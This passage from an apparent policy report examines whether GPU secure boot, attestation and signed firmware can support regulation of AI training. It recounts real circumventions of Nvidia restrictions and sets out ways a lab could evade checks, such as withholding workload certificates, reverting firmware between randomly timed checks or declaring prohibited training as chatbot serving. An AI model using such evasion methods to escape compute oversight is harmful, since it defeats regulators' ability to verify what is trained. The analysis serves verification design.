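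Nvidia is less likely to make this mistake with a GPU, because it signs the firmware itself and doesn't depend on hundreds of manufacturers to replace a sample key. It has made other process mistakes, such as accidentally publishing a developer driver in 2021. A regulator should worry more about whether outsiders could detect such a mistake. Binarly could find the PKfail test keys because PC firmware images are easy to download and the keys inside them are readable. If an H100's boot ROM or fuses accepted a forgotten test key, outsiders would have no comparable file to search.

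### Logs, double approval and what to inspect

A maker can restrict service access by making each token work on only one chip, requiring two people to approve it and logging every use on a server. These measures help against a careless technician or a single dishonest one, but they are much weaker if the maker itself is dishonest or someone steals the signing key.

A log on the signing server records only the tokens that the server signed, so someone with a copy of the key could sign others elsewhere without appearing in the log. To detect this, the regulator needs a second record that the maker can't edit. Each chip could blow a fuse whenever it accepted an unlock and include the total in its attestation report. If the log showed 312 unlocks and the chips reported 315, the regulator would know to look for three unlogged ones. The fuse would have to blow before the chip opened its debug functions,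 and the count would still miss unlocks on chips that never reported again.

Double approval is also weaker if both approvers work for Nvidia, because they have the same managers and are subject to the same secret government orders. Unlocks could instead require signatures from both Nvidia and a treaty body, like the jointly signed firmware suggested earlier. But if 2% of 100,000 GPUs fail each year and each failed GPU needs an unlock, the treaty body would have to consider 2,000 requests a year, or about eight every working day. Its staff might soon approve them without much thought.

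Contractors are harder to supervise than the maker's own staff. Even OpenTitan's security model assumes that the factory making the wafers doesn't collude with the contractor that packages and tests the chips. A commercial customer may accept that assumption, but a state worried about a rival's chips might object that both companies are in the same country.

To believe that service access was under control, a regulator would have to inspect at least these things:

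- The chip's design, for a full list of states, what each one allows and every route between them. The regulator would then need to test some finished GPUs to confirm that they match.
- The keys that can authorize an unlock, and everyone who can use them. In Nvidia's instructions for network adapters, each public key has separate settings that appear to control whether it can approve firmware and whether it can approve CS tokens. The regulator would want the equivalent list for GPUs.
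- The signing servers and repair sites, including those that contractors run, with the logs checked against the totals from the chips.
- A sample of returned GPUs, followed from the owner to the repair bench and on to disposal. Any GPU that goes back into service with its old identity after a full unlock would need an explanation.

This is a lot of access to ask of a company that hasn't published its GPUs' life-cycle states. It may be easier to remove the return route, as OpenTitan's production-end state does. Nvidia couldn't then unlock those GPUs when they failed, but it could still learn about most defects from GPUs of the same design sold outside the scheme. If the scheme covered every GPU, Nvidia could leave the route open on one in a thousand, chosen at random, and give the regulator their serial numbers.

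## How Nvidia's signed firmware has held up since 2014

Outsiders can't inspect much of the security inside Nvidia's newest GPUs, but they can examine the company's record. Since 2014, Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit what owners can do with its GPUs, and some owners have tried to get around those limits for almost as long. They wanted faster games, an open driver, more cryptocurrency or cheap memory for AI. As far as anyone knows, none of them was evading a regulator, but the firmware restricted them in roughly the way an offline licence would. Their results are therefore some of the best evidence about premises 2 and 4.

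### The open Linux driver

The restrictions began with Maxwell, a generation of GPUs from 2014. That September, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (Ritger, 2014) warned the developers of Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver, that some functions of these chips would work only with firmware signed by Nvidia. Ritger, who worked for Nvidia, called the list of restricted functions "pretty small" but expected it to grow.

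Nouveau's developers couldn't sign their own firmware, so they had to wait nearly 17 months for Nvidia's first signed images for Maxwell. In *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, which accompanied the images, Courbot (2016) apologized for the delay. The images made graphics acceleration possible, but according to the Nouveau project's *Status Report*, Nouveau still couldn't control fans, change clock speeds efficiently or switch off idle circuits because the firmware for the power-management controller was missing.

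The clock speed mattered most to users, because these GPUs start at low clock speeds and Nouveau had no practical way to raise them. More than ten years after Ritger's warning, Ekstrand (2025), in *nvk enabled for maxwell, pascal, and volta gpus*, described most Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards as "stuck forever at boot clocks". For Turing and later GPUs, Nvidia eventually released firmware for the GPU System Processor that Nouveau could also use. Airlie, in *nouveau*, dates this to the 515 series of Nvidia's drivers. Nvidia solved the problem on these newer GPUs by supplying more signed firmware, and kept the signature check in place.

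This is the longest-lasting restriction of the group, and its effect was much like that of an expired licence. The GPU ran slowly because the owner's software lacked something only Nvidia could sign. Few owners had a reason to attack the check, though, because they could get full speed by installing Nvidia's own driver for free. Nouveau is also part of the Linux kernel, whose maintainers would be unlikely to distribute an attack on a GPU's security processor. The case is good evidence that signed firmware can hold back capable programmers who follow the rules, but weak evidence about an owner who would gain a lot by breaking them and has no free alternative.

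### The mining limit

In February 2021, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that it had limited to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. An Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

A month later, Nvidia accidentally removed the mining limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that owners only had to install a developer driver Nvidia had published, version 470.05. Nvidia explained that the driver contained internal development code that lifted the limit "in some configurations". It withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

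The mistake was in Nvidia's release process, and nobody had to break any cryptography to use it. The handshake didn't block the driver because the driver was genuine. An exception to a rule that Nvidia signs by accident is as useful to an owner as the deliberate one a treaty negotiator might worry about, and everyone can download it. Nvidia had no way to take the driver back from people who had it, but it could change the cards it hadn't yet sold. That summer it released new versions of the RTX 3060 and several other cards with a revised limit.

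Outsiders took longer to remove the limit. NiceHash, a cryptocurrency-mining company, fully removed it from most of the affected cards in early May 2022, about 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, NiceHash soon got the two remaining models to 90% of full speed. Those two had a third version of the limit and had been on sale for only a few months. An unlocked RTX 3060 could make about 50 million mining guesses per second, roughly 25 million more than it could with the limit.

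NiceHash published few details, so it isn't clear which layer failed. The unlock came in an ordinary mining program that ran with Nvidia's own drivers, which suggests miners didn't have to install altered firmware. The program might have made mining look like some other kind of work, or it might have exploited a bug to turn the limit off. Either way, the limit could have failed even though secure boot worked as designed. Nvidia could have released a new driver that tried to detect the program, but miners would have had no reason to install it.

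The case is a warning to regulators about rules that depend on recognizing what a GPU is doing. Miners could run a program, see whether the card slowed down, change the program and try again as often as they liked. An AI laboratory could do the same with a rule meant to detect large training runs.

### The stolen certificates

In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole a large collection of Nvidia's internal files and demanded, among other things, that the company remove the mining limit. The files it leaked included two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals used the certificates to pass off malware as Nvidia software.

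Windows uses certificates of this kind to identify who published a program or driver. A GPU doesn't use them to check its firmware, which Nvidia signs with a separate key. The thieves could use the two stolen keys to sign a malicious Windows driver, but not firmware that a GPU would accept. There is no public sign that they also got the firmware key. If they had, modified firmware for the newest gaming cards would probably have appeared soon afterwards, since plenty of owners wanted it.

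Microsoft could block the two stolen certificates in Windows. A stolen firmware key would be much harder to deal with, because GPUs already sold would accept firmware signed with it until their owners installed an update that revoked it. The theft shows that outsiders can get private signing keys out of Nvidia, though it isn't evidence of a flaw in the company's secure boot. A regulator would want to know how much better Nvidia protects the firmware key.

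### Modified firmware and swapped firmware

The firmware on a gaming card's circuit board, the VBIOS, sets the card's voltages, power limit and fan speeds. Hobbyists used to edit these settings to make their cards faster or quieter, until Nvidia introduced signature checks with its Maxwell generation. In August 2023, two people independently released tools that got around some of Nvidia's restrictions. The tools had different effects on older and newer cards, although news reports described their release as the end of the signature lock.

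TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* (2023) reported that owners could install firmware they had modified on cards up to Turing, which dates from 2018. If so, the signature check failed after nine years on the oldest of these cards and five on the newest. But the report may overstate what owners could do, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* notes that one of the two developers involved didn't believe modified firmware could be installed.

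On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, owners could only replace one Nvidia-signed firmware image with another. Nvidia's update program normally blocks firmware meant for a different manufacturer's card, but the new tools skipped this check. The owner of an RTX 4090 could, for example, install an image that allowed 1.1 volts instead of 1.07. The signature check still worked, and the image passed it because Nvidia had signed it.

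Both tools were lightly altered copies of Nvidia's own update program, so at least on the newer cards, the check that failed ran on the owner's computer, where the owner could edit it. Nvidia can't fix such a check by publishing a better update program, because owners can keep using the old one, so it would have to put the check in the chip.

Suppose Nvidia sold the same GPU as two models, an export model whose firmware checks for a licence and a domestic model whose firmware doesn't. If the GPU accepted any firmware with a valid signature, a foreign owner could install the domestic firmware on an export model. To prevent this, each signed image would have to list the models it was for, and the boot code would have to compare that list with a value in the chip's fuses. Attestation might also reveal the swap, but only if the owner sent a report.

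### The CMP 170HX

The CMP 170HX is the closest real example of the kind of limit offline licensing would impose. Nvidia launched it in 2021 for cryptocurrency miners, at a price of $4,300. It contains the GA100, the same silicon as the A100 data-center GPU, but Nvidia used chips that hadn't met the A100's standards and turned off much of what still worked. Software could use only 8 or 10 gigabytes of the much larger memory in the package. Nvidia also slowed the card's connection to the host and some kinds of arithmetic that AI programs rely on.

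Owners recovered part of the arithmetic speed fairly early by rewriting programs to avoid the instructions Nvidia had slowed down. The memory limit lasted about five years. In June 2026, Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which describes a way past a safeguard against memory corruption in the GPU's security processor. A community project then used this work to lift most of the card's limits entirely in software (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*).

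A user posted one set of measurements, taken on eight rented cards in July 2026, on Nvidia's developer forum in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card had 64 gigabytes of usable memory instead of 8. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), a card reached 12.6 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), compared with 0.39 when locked. Some 8-bit arithmetic was still restricted.

This is one person's benchmark, but the FP32 figure is plausible. An A100 has 108 working processor blocks and a rated FP32 speed of 19.5 TFLOPS. The CMP 170HX has 70 blocks, so at the same clock speed it should reach 19.5 × 70/108, or about 12.6 TFLOPS. The eight cards performed within 2.5% of each other, and all passed a full memory test. Other cards may do worse, because Nvidia turned off some memory to keep the card from competing with the A100 and some because it was defective, and a buyer can't tell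 which in advance.

Together, the eight unlocked cards ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at about 30 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second. One compressed version of that model takes up 388 gigabytes, which fits in the 512 gigabytes of memory the unlocked cards had between them but would not fit in the 64 gigabytes of eight locked cards.

When locked, the card ran FP32 programs at about 3% of the speed it could reach, close to the 1% in RAND's version of offline licensing. The limit mostly worked for years. Then one flaw let people remove it from many cards, with almost no extra effort for each additional card.

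A second attack followed later that year. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher who goes by Kate used fault injection to write fuses Nvidia had meant to lock. Kate's cards had up to 80 gigabytes of memory, though one of the ten examined had only 64 healthy gigabytes. They also had 120 to 126 working processor blocks, more than Nvidia enables on an A100. In one test of 16-bit arithmetic, an unlocked card was about 1.2 times as fast as an A100, but the test didn't cover the specialized circuits that do most AI calculations. Kate also hadn't got the fast connection between GPUs fully working, so these cards would be hard to combine into a large training cluster.

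According to Kate, the attack works because blowing some fuses on the GA100 removes restrictions. A blown fuse is permanent, so a careful designer makes each one add a restriction. This weakness matters more than the attack's speed, and a regulator should ask Nvidia what every security fuse on its newer GPUs does when blown. If any of them removes a restriction, an owner who finds a way to write fuses could remove that restriction permanently.

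The physical attack takes between one and 48 hours per card. If the average were ten hours, 12 automated benches could attack 10,000 cards in about a year. That would slow down a large owner but probably not stop one. Kate reported using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to design the circuit board for the attack, so such equipment may be getting cheaper to develop.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have responded publicly to either attack. TechRadar reports that Kate told Nvidia's product security team before publishing, and that the company can do little about cards already in use because the fuse problem is in the silicon. Pry's flaw might be easier to fix if it is in replaceable firmware, but the owners of these cards want the flaw and would not update.

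None of these reports claims that anyone copied a GPU's identity key or forged an attestation report. The evidence counts against premise 2 on the GA100, and against premise 4 as it applies to premise 2, but it leaves premise 1 untested. Pry and Kate's results are for the mining card, which uses the same silicon as the A100. An A100 might have extra protection, but a regulator who wanted to add a licence check to existing A100s should assume that owners could remove it until Nvidia shows otherwise.

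### Attackers' motives and the age of the design

Hopper's FSP-based boot sequence is newer than anything in these cases, so the earlier failures don't necessarily apply to it. Nvidia has also been replacing its Falcon controllers, the type that Pry attacked, with RISC-V cores. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) dates the start of the change to 2016. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), Nvidia's abstract for a DEF CON talk, says that each chipset now has 10 to 40 of these cores and that Nvidia built its own security architecture for them. These are the company's claims about its own design, but it has probably learned something from a decade of attacks.

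The difficulty is that the newer GPUs have had a much easier time so far:

| Restriction | Introduced | Who wanted to remove it | Time until outsiders publicly got around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware on Maxwell | 2014 | Open-source developers and hobbyists | About 9 years |
| Signed firmware on Turing | 2018 | Hobbyists | About 5 years |
| Mining limit on gaming cards | 2021 | Professional miners | About 14 months |
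| Limits on the CMP 170HX | 2021 | Buyers of cheap AI hardware | About 5 years |
| Secure boot on Hopper | 2022 | Few people so far | No known case |

These times depend at least as much on motive as on the quality of the design. The mining limit was newer than the Maxwell checks but lasted about an eighth as long, and removing it could double a miner's output. The CMP 170HX sold for around $250 before the software unlock, when few people cared what was inside it. Once the unlock was public, during a severe memory shortage, the price rose above $1,000. The timing of Pry's paper may be partly chance, since academics don't choose their subjects by resale prices. But the increase shows that buyers valued the missing memory at $750 or more per card.

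Almost nobody has had that sort of reason to attack an H100, because Nvidia sells it with its full performance available. Under offline licensing, though, an owner whose $30,000 GPU had dropped to 1% of its speed would gain up to $30,000 by restoring it, or 40 times the premium that buyers paid for an unlockable mining card.

The lack of a public break is therefore some evidence that the firmware is secure, but how strong depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that Hopper has a flaw an owner could use to run altered firmware. If few people have looked, and such a flaw would have had only a 20% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none lowers the probability of a flaw to 44%. If many people had looked, and the chance of it becoming public was 80%, the probability would fall to 17%. These numbers are invented, but Hopper is surely closer to the first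 case, because an H100 is expensive and, as Gu and colleagues found, its confidential-computing system is difficult to inspect.

A regulator could move Hopper towards the second case before relying on it. It could buy 50 H100s for about $1.5 million, load them with a trial version of the licence check, and give them to research groups with permission to destroy them. Nvidia's gaming and mining cards got this kind of testing for free after Nvidia had sold them.

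## What a boot-time measurement says about later computation

An owner can train a prohibited model without tampering with a GPU's firmware, because genuine firmware will run the training program too. This is a problem for premise 5, that the firmware a chip loaded determines what the chip later computes. Even if every GPU had a secret key, ran only signed firmware and reported it truthfully, a regulator would still need some way to connect the firmware to what the GPU computed.

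### What a GPU report covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from checking a GPU's attestation report. The current version has 31 fields for each GPU, and about two-thirds show whether a certificate, signature or reference file passed its check. The others include the GPU's model and unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and the debug functions are on. An optional field lists the GPU's physical links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs within a system. The debug field would help a regulator, but *GPU Claims* doesn't explain whether the field's value comes from the GPU's signed measurements.

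Nvidia's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. A developer in the thread had loaded a modified kernel driver and found that the GPU still passed the check.

No field describes the programs that ran, the model or data they used, how long they ran, or how many GPUs worked on the same job. The list of NVSwitch links comes closest to giving that number, but it shows only how the GPUs are wired.

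Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says that GPU attestation identifies Nvidia's software versions and helps customers look for possible vulnerabilities. Nvidia's Attestation Suite documentation goes further and describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The attestation fields support "authentic" and "unmodified" much better than "operating as intended".

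### Two valid reports, two different jobs

Suppose a laboratory has two H100s with the same firmware, both in confidential mode. At 9:00 a regulator sends each a random number, and both return valid reports in which all 64 measurement records match Nvidia's reference values. At 9:05 the laboratory starts using one GPU to serve a customer-service chatbot and adds the other to a training run for a model that a treaty prohibits.

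The two reports differ only in their random numbers, signatures and the details that identify each GPU. This would still be true if the regulator requested new reports at noon, because neither job changes the firmware.

The programs that do the AI work reach the GPU after it has booted. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work for Nvidia, describe in *WarpGuard* (2026) how software on the server's processor selects a program, copies it into GPU memory and sends a command to start it. They write that this software doesn't check whether the program is the intended one.

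Premise 5 is false for current GPUs, because a GPU's firmware manages memory and starts whatever programs the owner supplies. It would be true for a washing machine's controller, whose firmware does all of its computation. A regulator could make a weaker version true for GPUs by permitting only firmware releases that contain a rule about which programs may run. A report showing one of those releases would then be evidence that the rule was in place.

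### Code that changes after the check

That evidence also depends on the firmware staying the same after the GPU measures it. Security researchers call the gap between checking code and using it the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) point out in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* that malware can infect a device, do its work and erase itself before the next check.

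Suppose a GPU boots at 9:00 and records the hash of a genuine resource manager. At 10:00 the owner exploits a bug to overwrite part of the resource manager in memory. When the regulator requests a report at 11:00, the GPU signs the hash from 9:00, which doesn't reflect the change. Nvidia says that hardware prevents anyone from changing loaded firmware, so the owner would also need a way around that protection.

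An attacker can sometimes change what code does without changing the code. Programs keep a list of addresses to return to after finishing a subtask. If a program copies too much data into a fixed space, the excess can overwrite one of these addresses and send the program to a different one. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced this kind of attack on a GPU program. The program's hash stayed the same, so a check at loading could not have detected the attack.

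In Nvidia's list of fields, "runtime measurements" seems to mean only the values from the GPU, as opposed to Nvidia's reference values, so the term probably doesn't imply that the GPU keeps checking its code as it runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe existing GPU attestation as limited to verification at load time.

### What repeated checks add

A regulator can shorten the gap by asking for reports more often, with a new random number each time. This works best against an owner who switches between firmware releases. Suppose rollback protection is off and the owner wants to run an old release that lacks the operation counter. If the regulator checks every hour on the hour, the owner can load the old release at 10:05 and restore the new one by 10:55.

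Random timing makes running the old release between checks much riskier. If the GPU runs the old release 10% of the time and the regulator makes 24 checks a day at random, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^24, or 8%. After two days it is below 1%. This assumes that the owner has to reply before they could restart the GPU with the new release. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include randomly timed requests among several ways to show that firmware has been present continuously. They warn that such requests may not work in a data center that is cut off from outside networks for security.

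*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes RATA, De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's method for detecting code changes on small devices without frequent checks. Hardware records when the program memory last changed, and software can't edit that record. The device includes the time in its report. If the last authorized update was on Sunday but the memory changed on Tuesday, the verifier can tell that something altered the code, even if the original code is now back.

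Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for AI chips, a counter that goes up on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Nvidia's current report has no field for such a counter, and adding one would probably require new hardware.

Neither method would help with the two H100s in the example. Both would pass every check because their firmware never changed.

### Three ways to reach the workload

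To learn about the work itself, a regulator has to extend the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for the evidence to mean anything. There are three main ways to do this:

| Approach | What the regulator must also trust | What current GPUs provide |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the virtual machine and its software | The server's processor, operating system, driver and model loader | Confidential mode and GPU reports that a verifier can combine with the processor's |
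| Permit only approved programs | Whoever approves the programs, and the code that checks them | A check that some commands came from the right virtual machine |
| Record or limit work in GPU firmware | New firmware, and records that the owner can't reset | Secure boot, a signing key and performance counters |

### Measuring the virtual machine

Commercial services already support part of the first approach. Intel recommends attesting the processor and GPU together and supports up to eight GPUs in one request. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a standard format for the combined results on Microsoft's cloud.

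*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) extends this as far as the model in a working system:

1. The processor's report covers the virtual machine's image, the hashes of the software packages it may run and the commands that start them.
2. One of those programs checks the GPU's attestation report and confirms that confidential mode is on.
3. A loader compares the downloaded model files with hashes fixed in the measured software.
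4. If everything matches, the program that serves the model starts.

A user who knows what the measured software does can tell which model it loaded, but relies on that software to check the GPU and the model correctly. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system that measures AI programs while they run. The module gets its signing keys from a separate configuration service, so a verifier must also trust that service.

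These systems still don't certify each output a model produces. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines certificates that would link an output to its input, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the protected environment where the output was produced. It finds that no vendor offers them and rates the idea as needing more research.

Training is harder to check than serving because nobody knows the hash of the final weights in advance. Petrie and Aarne reported that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on records that cover the software loaded at the start and any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs could then check how the developer trained the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested rerunning parts of the training and comparing the final weights with those in use. It estimated that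 this sort of check was one to four years away and said it was unclear whether existing chips were secure enough.

Ansari saw scale as the main limitation, because confidential mode didn't yet support jobs that used several GPUs. Blackwell's confidential mode, as Asad and Grunseid describe it, now covers several linked GPUs. But the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers, so a regulator would have to link thousands of reports to one run.

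Petrie and Aarne point out that a protected environment makes records harder to fake but doesn't stop a developer from using other software. The developer could run its chatbot in a measured virtual machine and do the prohibited training in an ordinary one.

### Permitting only approved programs

A GPU could refuse to start any program that a regulator hadn't approved, just as secure boot refuses unsigned firmware, but current GPUs don't do this. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's SEC2 processor can verify commands signed with a key it shares with the virtual machine. This shows that the commands came from that virtual machine, but an owner who controls the virtual machine can sign commands for any program.

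An approved list would also be hard to write. A large AI job consists of many small GPU programs. Serving a chatbot and training a model both need the program that multiplies matrices, so a regulator couldn't ban it without stopping both. The regulator would have to approve whole jobs, including the order of the programs and perhaps their data.

Lindenmeier and colleagues identify five ways to interfere with such a job:

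- hijack the program on the processor
- hijack a program on the GPU
- edit a GPU program before it loads
- replace one genuine GPU program with another
- change how many parallel threads a program uses

A list of approved hashes would catch only an edited program. One prototype traces both the processor and the GPU and compares their execution with a map of permitted paths. It worked with moderate slowdowns on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. But its security depends on the operating system, drivers and Nvidia's GPU software being trustworthy, and in a governance scheme the owner may control all of these.

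The prototype also doesn't address code injection. Nvidia GPUs can run instructions from writable memory, so a bug in an approved program might let the owner add new code after the check.

### Recording or limiting work in GPU firmware

Putting the check in signed GPU firmware reduces this dependence on the owner's server. Petrie and Aarne note that the GPU System Processor can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. In principle, its firmware could read the programs and data in memory, count operations or slow the chip down.

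O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. Compute accounting adds up clock cycles or other measures of activity. Workload classification is an attempt to tell training from serving by patterns such as long periods of steady heavy use and particular kinds of communication between GPUs. Detailed verification examines properties of the model or training data.

Accounting is the easiest task for the firmware, but it wouldn't distinguish the chatbot from the prohibited training if both used the same amount of computing. Classification might distinguish them, though an owner could add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern or divide the work between data centers. Detailed verification is the hardest because the firmware has to find the relevant data and interpret it.

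Because the GPU System Processor communicates only with the kernel driver, its firmware might have to search memory for user programs instead of inspecting each one as it arrives.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues set out the most complete public proposal for using secure boot as the basis for a record of what AI chips compute. The chips would sign a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. Both the AI chips and the servers' processors would need secure boot that the owner couldn't secretly turn off. This secure boot would cover their "system software", including the operating system and firmware.

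At the start of each job, the owner would declare whether it was training or serving, and where in memory or network traffic the model and data would be. The system software would then check the declaration against what the chips did. During training, for example, GPUs repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the declared weights should take part in that exchange. The software could also check the model's safety-test results, or sign a log that the regulator could later examine on protected hardware.

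The software has to monitor what happens within the cluster, not just a job's final output, because an owner could hide a prohibited model's weights in a file that looks like ordinary text or images.

The chips must also check each other. Otherwise the owner could run a job on 1,000 connected chips of which only 100 issue certificates, and the certificates would describe only a tenth of the job. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require proof that its neighbors run the required software, or that the main processor list every chip in the certificate.

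### Authentic records and complete records

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 jobs in a month and its chips sign a certificate for each. The laboratory deletes the three certificates for a prohibited model and sends the regulator the other 97. All 97 signatures are valid, and the regulator cannot tell from the certificates that three are missing.

A signature can establish that a record is authentic, but not that the set of records is complete. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a platform that creates a signed record of every training job it runs, has this limit because it creates no record when a developer trains a model elsewhere.

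Baker and colleagues offer four ways to detect missing certificates:

- The chip stores the certificates, or a count of them, where only the system software can make changes.
- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it has had power continuously since the last check.
- Each certificate includes the computing time the job used, and the regulator compares the total with what the laboratory's chips could have done.
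- The chip sends its certificates to the regulator regularly and limits its own performance if it gets no confirmation.

With a stored count, the regulator would see that the chips had issued 100 certificates and ask for the other three. But the count goes up only if the software that maintains it is running. If the chip also accepts an old release without the counter, the laboratory can use that release for the three prohibited jobs and end the month with a count of 97, which matches the number of certificates issued. Records on the chip are complete only if every firmware image and operating system the chip accepts keeps them.

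This is why the proposal needs both permanent secure boot and control over who approves software. Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking the chip maker's keys may make it possible to transfer this control to the regulator. Otherwise the maker could still sign an exception.

Comparing computing time is a partial exception, because it can reveal a gap even if some software kept no records. Suppose the laboratory's 10,000 GPUs could provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and its certificates account for 6.5 million. The other 700,000 could have been idle time or a hidden job. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per GPU, they would be enough for about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The same gap every month for a year would exceed the threshold.

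The regulator would therefore want independent evidence of whether the GPUs were idle. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used current sensors on an H200, and its test recordings included training hidden within declared serving. Such sensors don't depend on the GPU's firmware, but somebody has to keep the owner from tampering with them.

### Why certificates aren't ready

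Baker and colleagues describe their paper as an early working paper without formal peer review. They think on-chip records could show the work more directly than outside sensors, but that owners will probably be able to get around them until much more research is done. They doubt that current or next-generation AI chips are secure enough. Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

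The system software would also be a large target. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues propose a much smaller operating system that does only what AI work and verification need, perhaps with mathematical proofs of its correctness.

Even trustworthy software might not detect a false declaration. The laboratory could declare the prohibited training as chatbot service, describe the training data as customer messages, and scramble the code to obscure its purpose. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They suggest examining how the code is organized and how data moves between chips, but they haven't built or tested a checker that an owner would struggle to fool.

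## Roots of trust in the cloud companies' own accelerators

Baker and colleagues' workload certificates depend on the chip maker signing software that the owner can't remove. With an Nvidia GPU, the maker and the owner are usually different companies. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI accelerators, called TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), Trainium and Maia, mainly for their own data centers. So the company that signs the firmware is often the one a regulator wants to check.

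### Google's Titan chip and TPUs

Google protects its servers with Titan, a small security chip on the circuit board beside the processor. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes in unusual detail how each Titan gets its identity. In an unoccupied room at a contractor's packaging and testing plant, a machine connects each new Titan to a provisioning device called a Scribe. The Titan generates a secret on the die, then outputs a public key authenticated with a "class key" built into the chip's logic. The Scribe signs this record, and Google stores it in a registry.

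A dishonest worker would need the class key to pass off a laptop as a new Titan chip. Stealing a Scribe wouldn't help much, because it loses its signing key when powered off.

When a server powers on, Google's Titan chip holds the main processor in reset while Titan's boot ROM checks Titan's own firmware. Titan then checks the signature on the firmware in the processor's flash memory and lets the processor start only if the signature is valid. The processor can be an ordinary CPU or a machine-learning accelerator. According to Google Cloud, each machine also has a credential that it can use only if its boot measurements satisfy Google's policy. A machine that starts the wrong software therefore can't prove its identity to the rest of Google's network.

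Because Titan is a separate chip, someone with access to the board can attack the wiring around it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* acknowledges that attackers can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the slow connection it uses. In Google's own buildings, the people who could do this are mainly rogue technicians.

For TPUs, the best source is Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a white paper about a service that processes phone users' private data. Google extended its server security architecture to TPU hardware with Trillium, the sixth generation. The resulting "hardened TPU platform" attests the software from the first mutable code up to the operating system, using factory-provisioned keys bound to Titan. The white paper doesn't mention a separate key in the TPU itself. If there isn't one, a valid signature identifies the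 board, not the TPU, and an owner could move the TPU to another board without the original identity moving with it.

Google checks these reports against its own internal reference values. An outside customer can't repeat the check without them.

### Amazon's Nitro and Microsoft's Cerberus

Amazon's equivalent is Nitro, a set of cards and chips that manage its servers from outside the main processor. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the root of trust is in the Nitro Controller, and a separate Nitro Security Chip extends that trust to the main board. The controller also manages the firmware loaded on the server.

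AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* credits Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary, with both the Nitro hardware and Trainium. Amazon's engineers write the firmware for the Nitro cards. Rama (2024) reported that Trainium2 would support the same "end-to-end encrypted flow" that Amazon planned for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Encrypting data on its way to and from the chip doesn't show whether a Trainium chip has its own identity key or checks its own firmware.

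AWS (2026) tells customers that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory, and that this protection also covers AI accelerators. Amazon backs the claim with hardware separation, software that has no login function, and its terms of service. Customers can sue if Amazon breaks those terms, but they first have to discover the breach.

Microsoft uses a security chip called Cerberus. According to Microsoft, each chip has a unique identity with a certificate chain that leads to Microsoft's certificate authority, and its measurements cover the host, the server's management controller and peripherals. An accelerator card would presumably count as a peripheral. *Maia 200*, Microsoft's launch announcement for its latest accelerator, attributes the chip's security to integration with the Azure control plane, the software that manages Microsoft's cloud. This leaves open whether Maia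 has a root of trust on the chip or relies on one elsewhere in the server.

| | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | Microsoft Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the identity | Titan | Nitro for the server; unclear for the chip | Probably Cerberus for the server; unclear for the chip |
| Checks firmware | Titan, before the processor starts | Nitro for the server; unclear for the chip | Cerberus measures peripherals; unclear for the chip |
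| Location of the documented root | On the board | On a Nitro card | Separate security chip |
| Outside evidence | Some software hashes and an audit of one service | An audit of Nitro | Certificates that lead back to Microsoft |

### Caliptra

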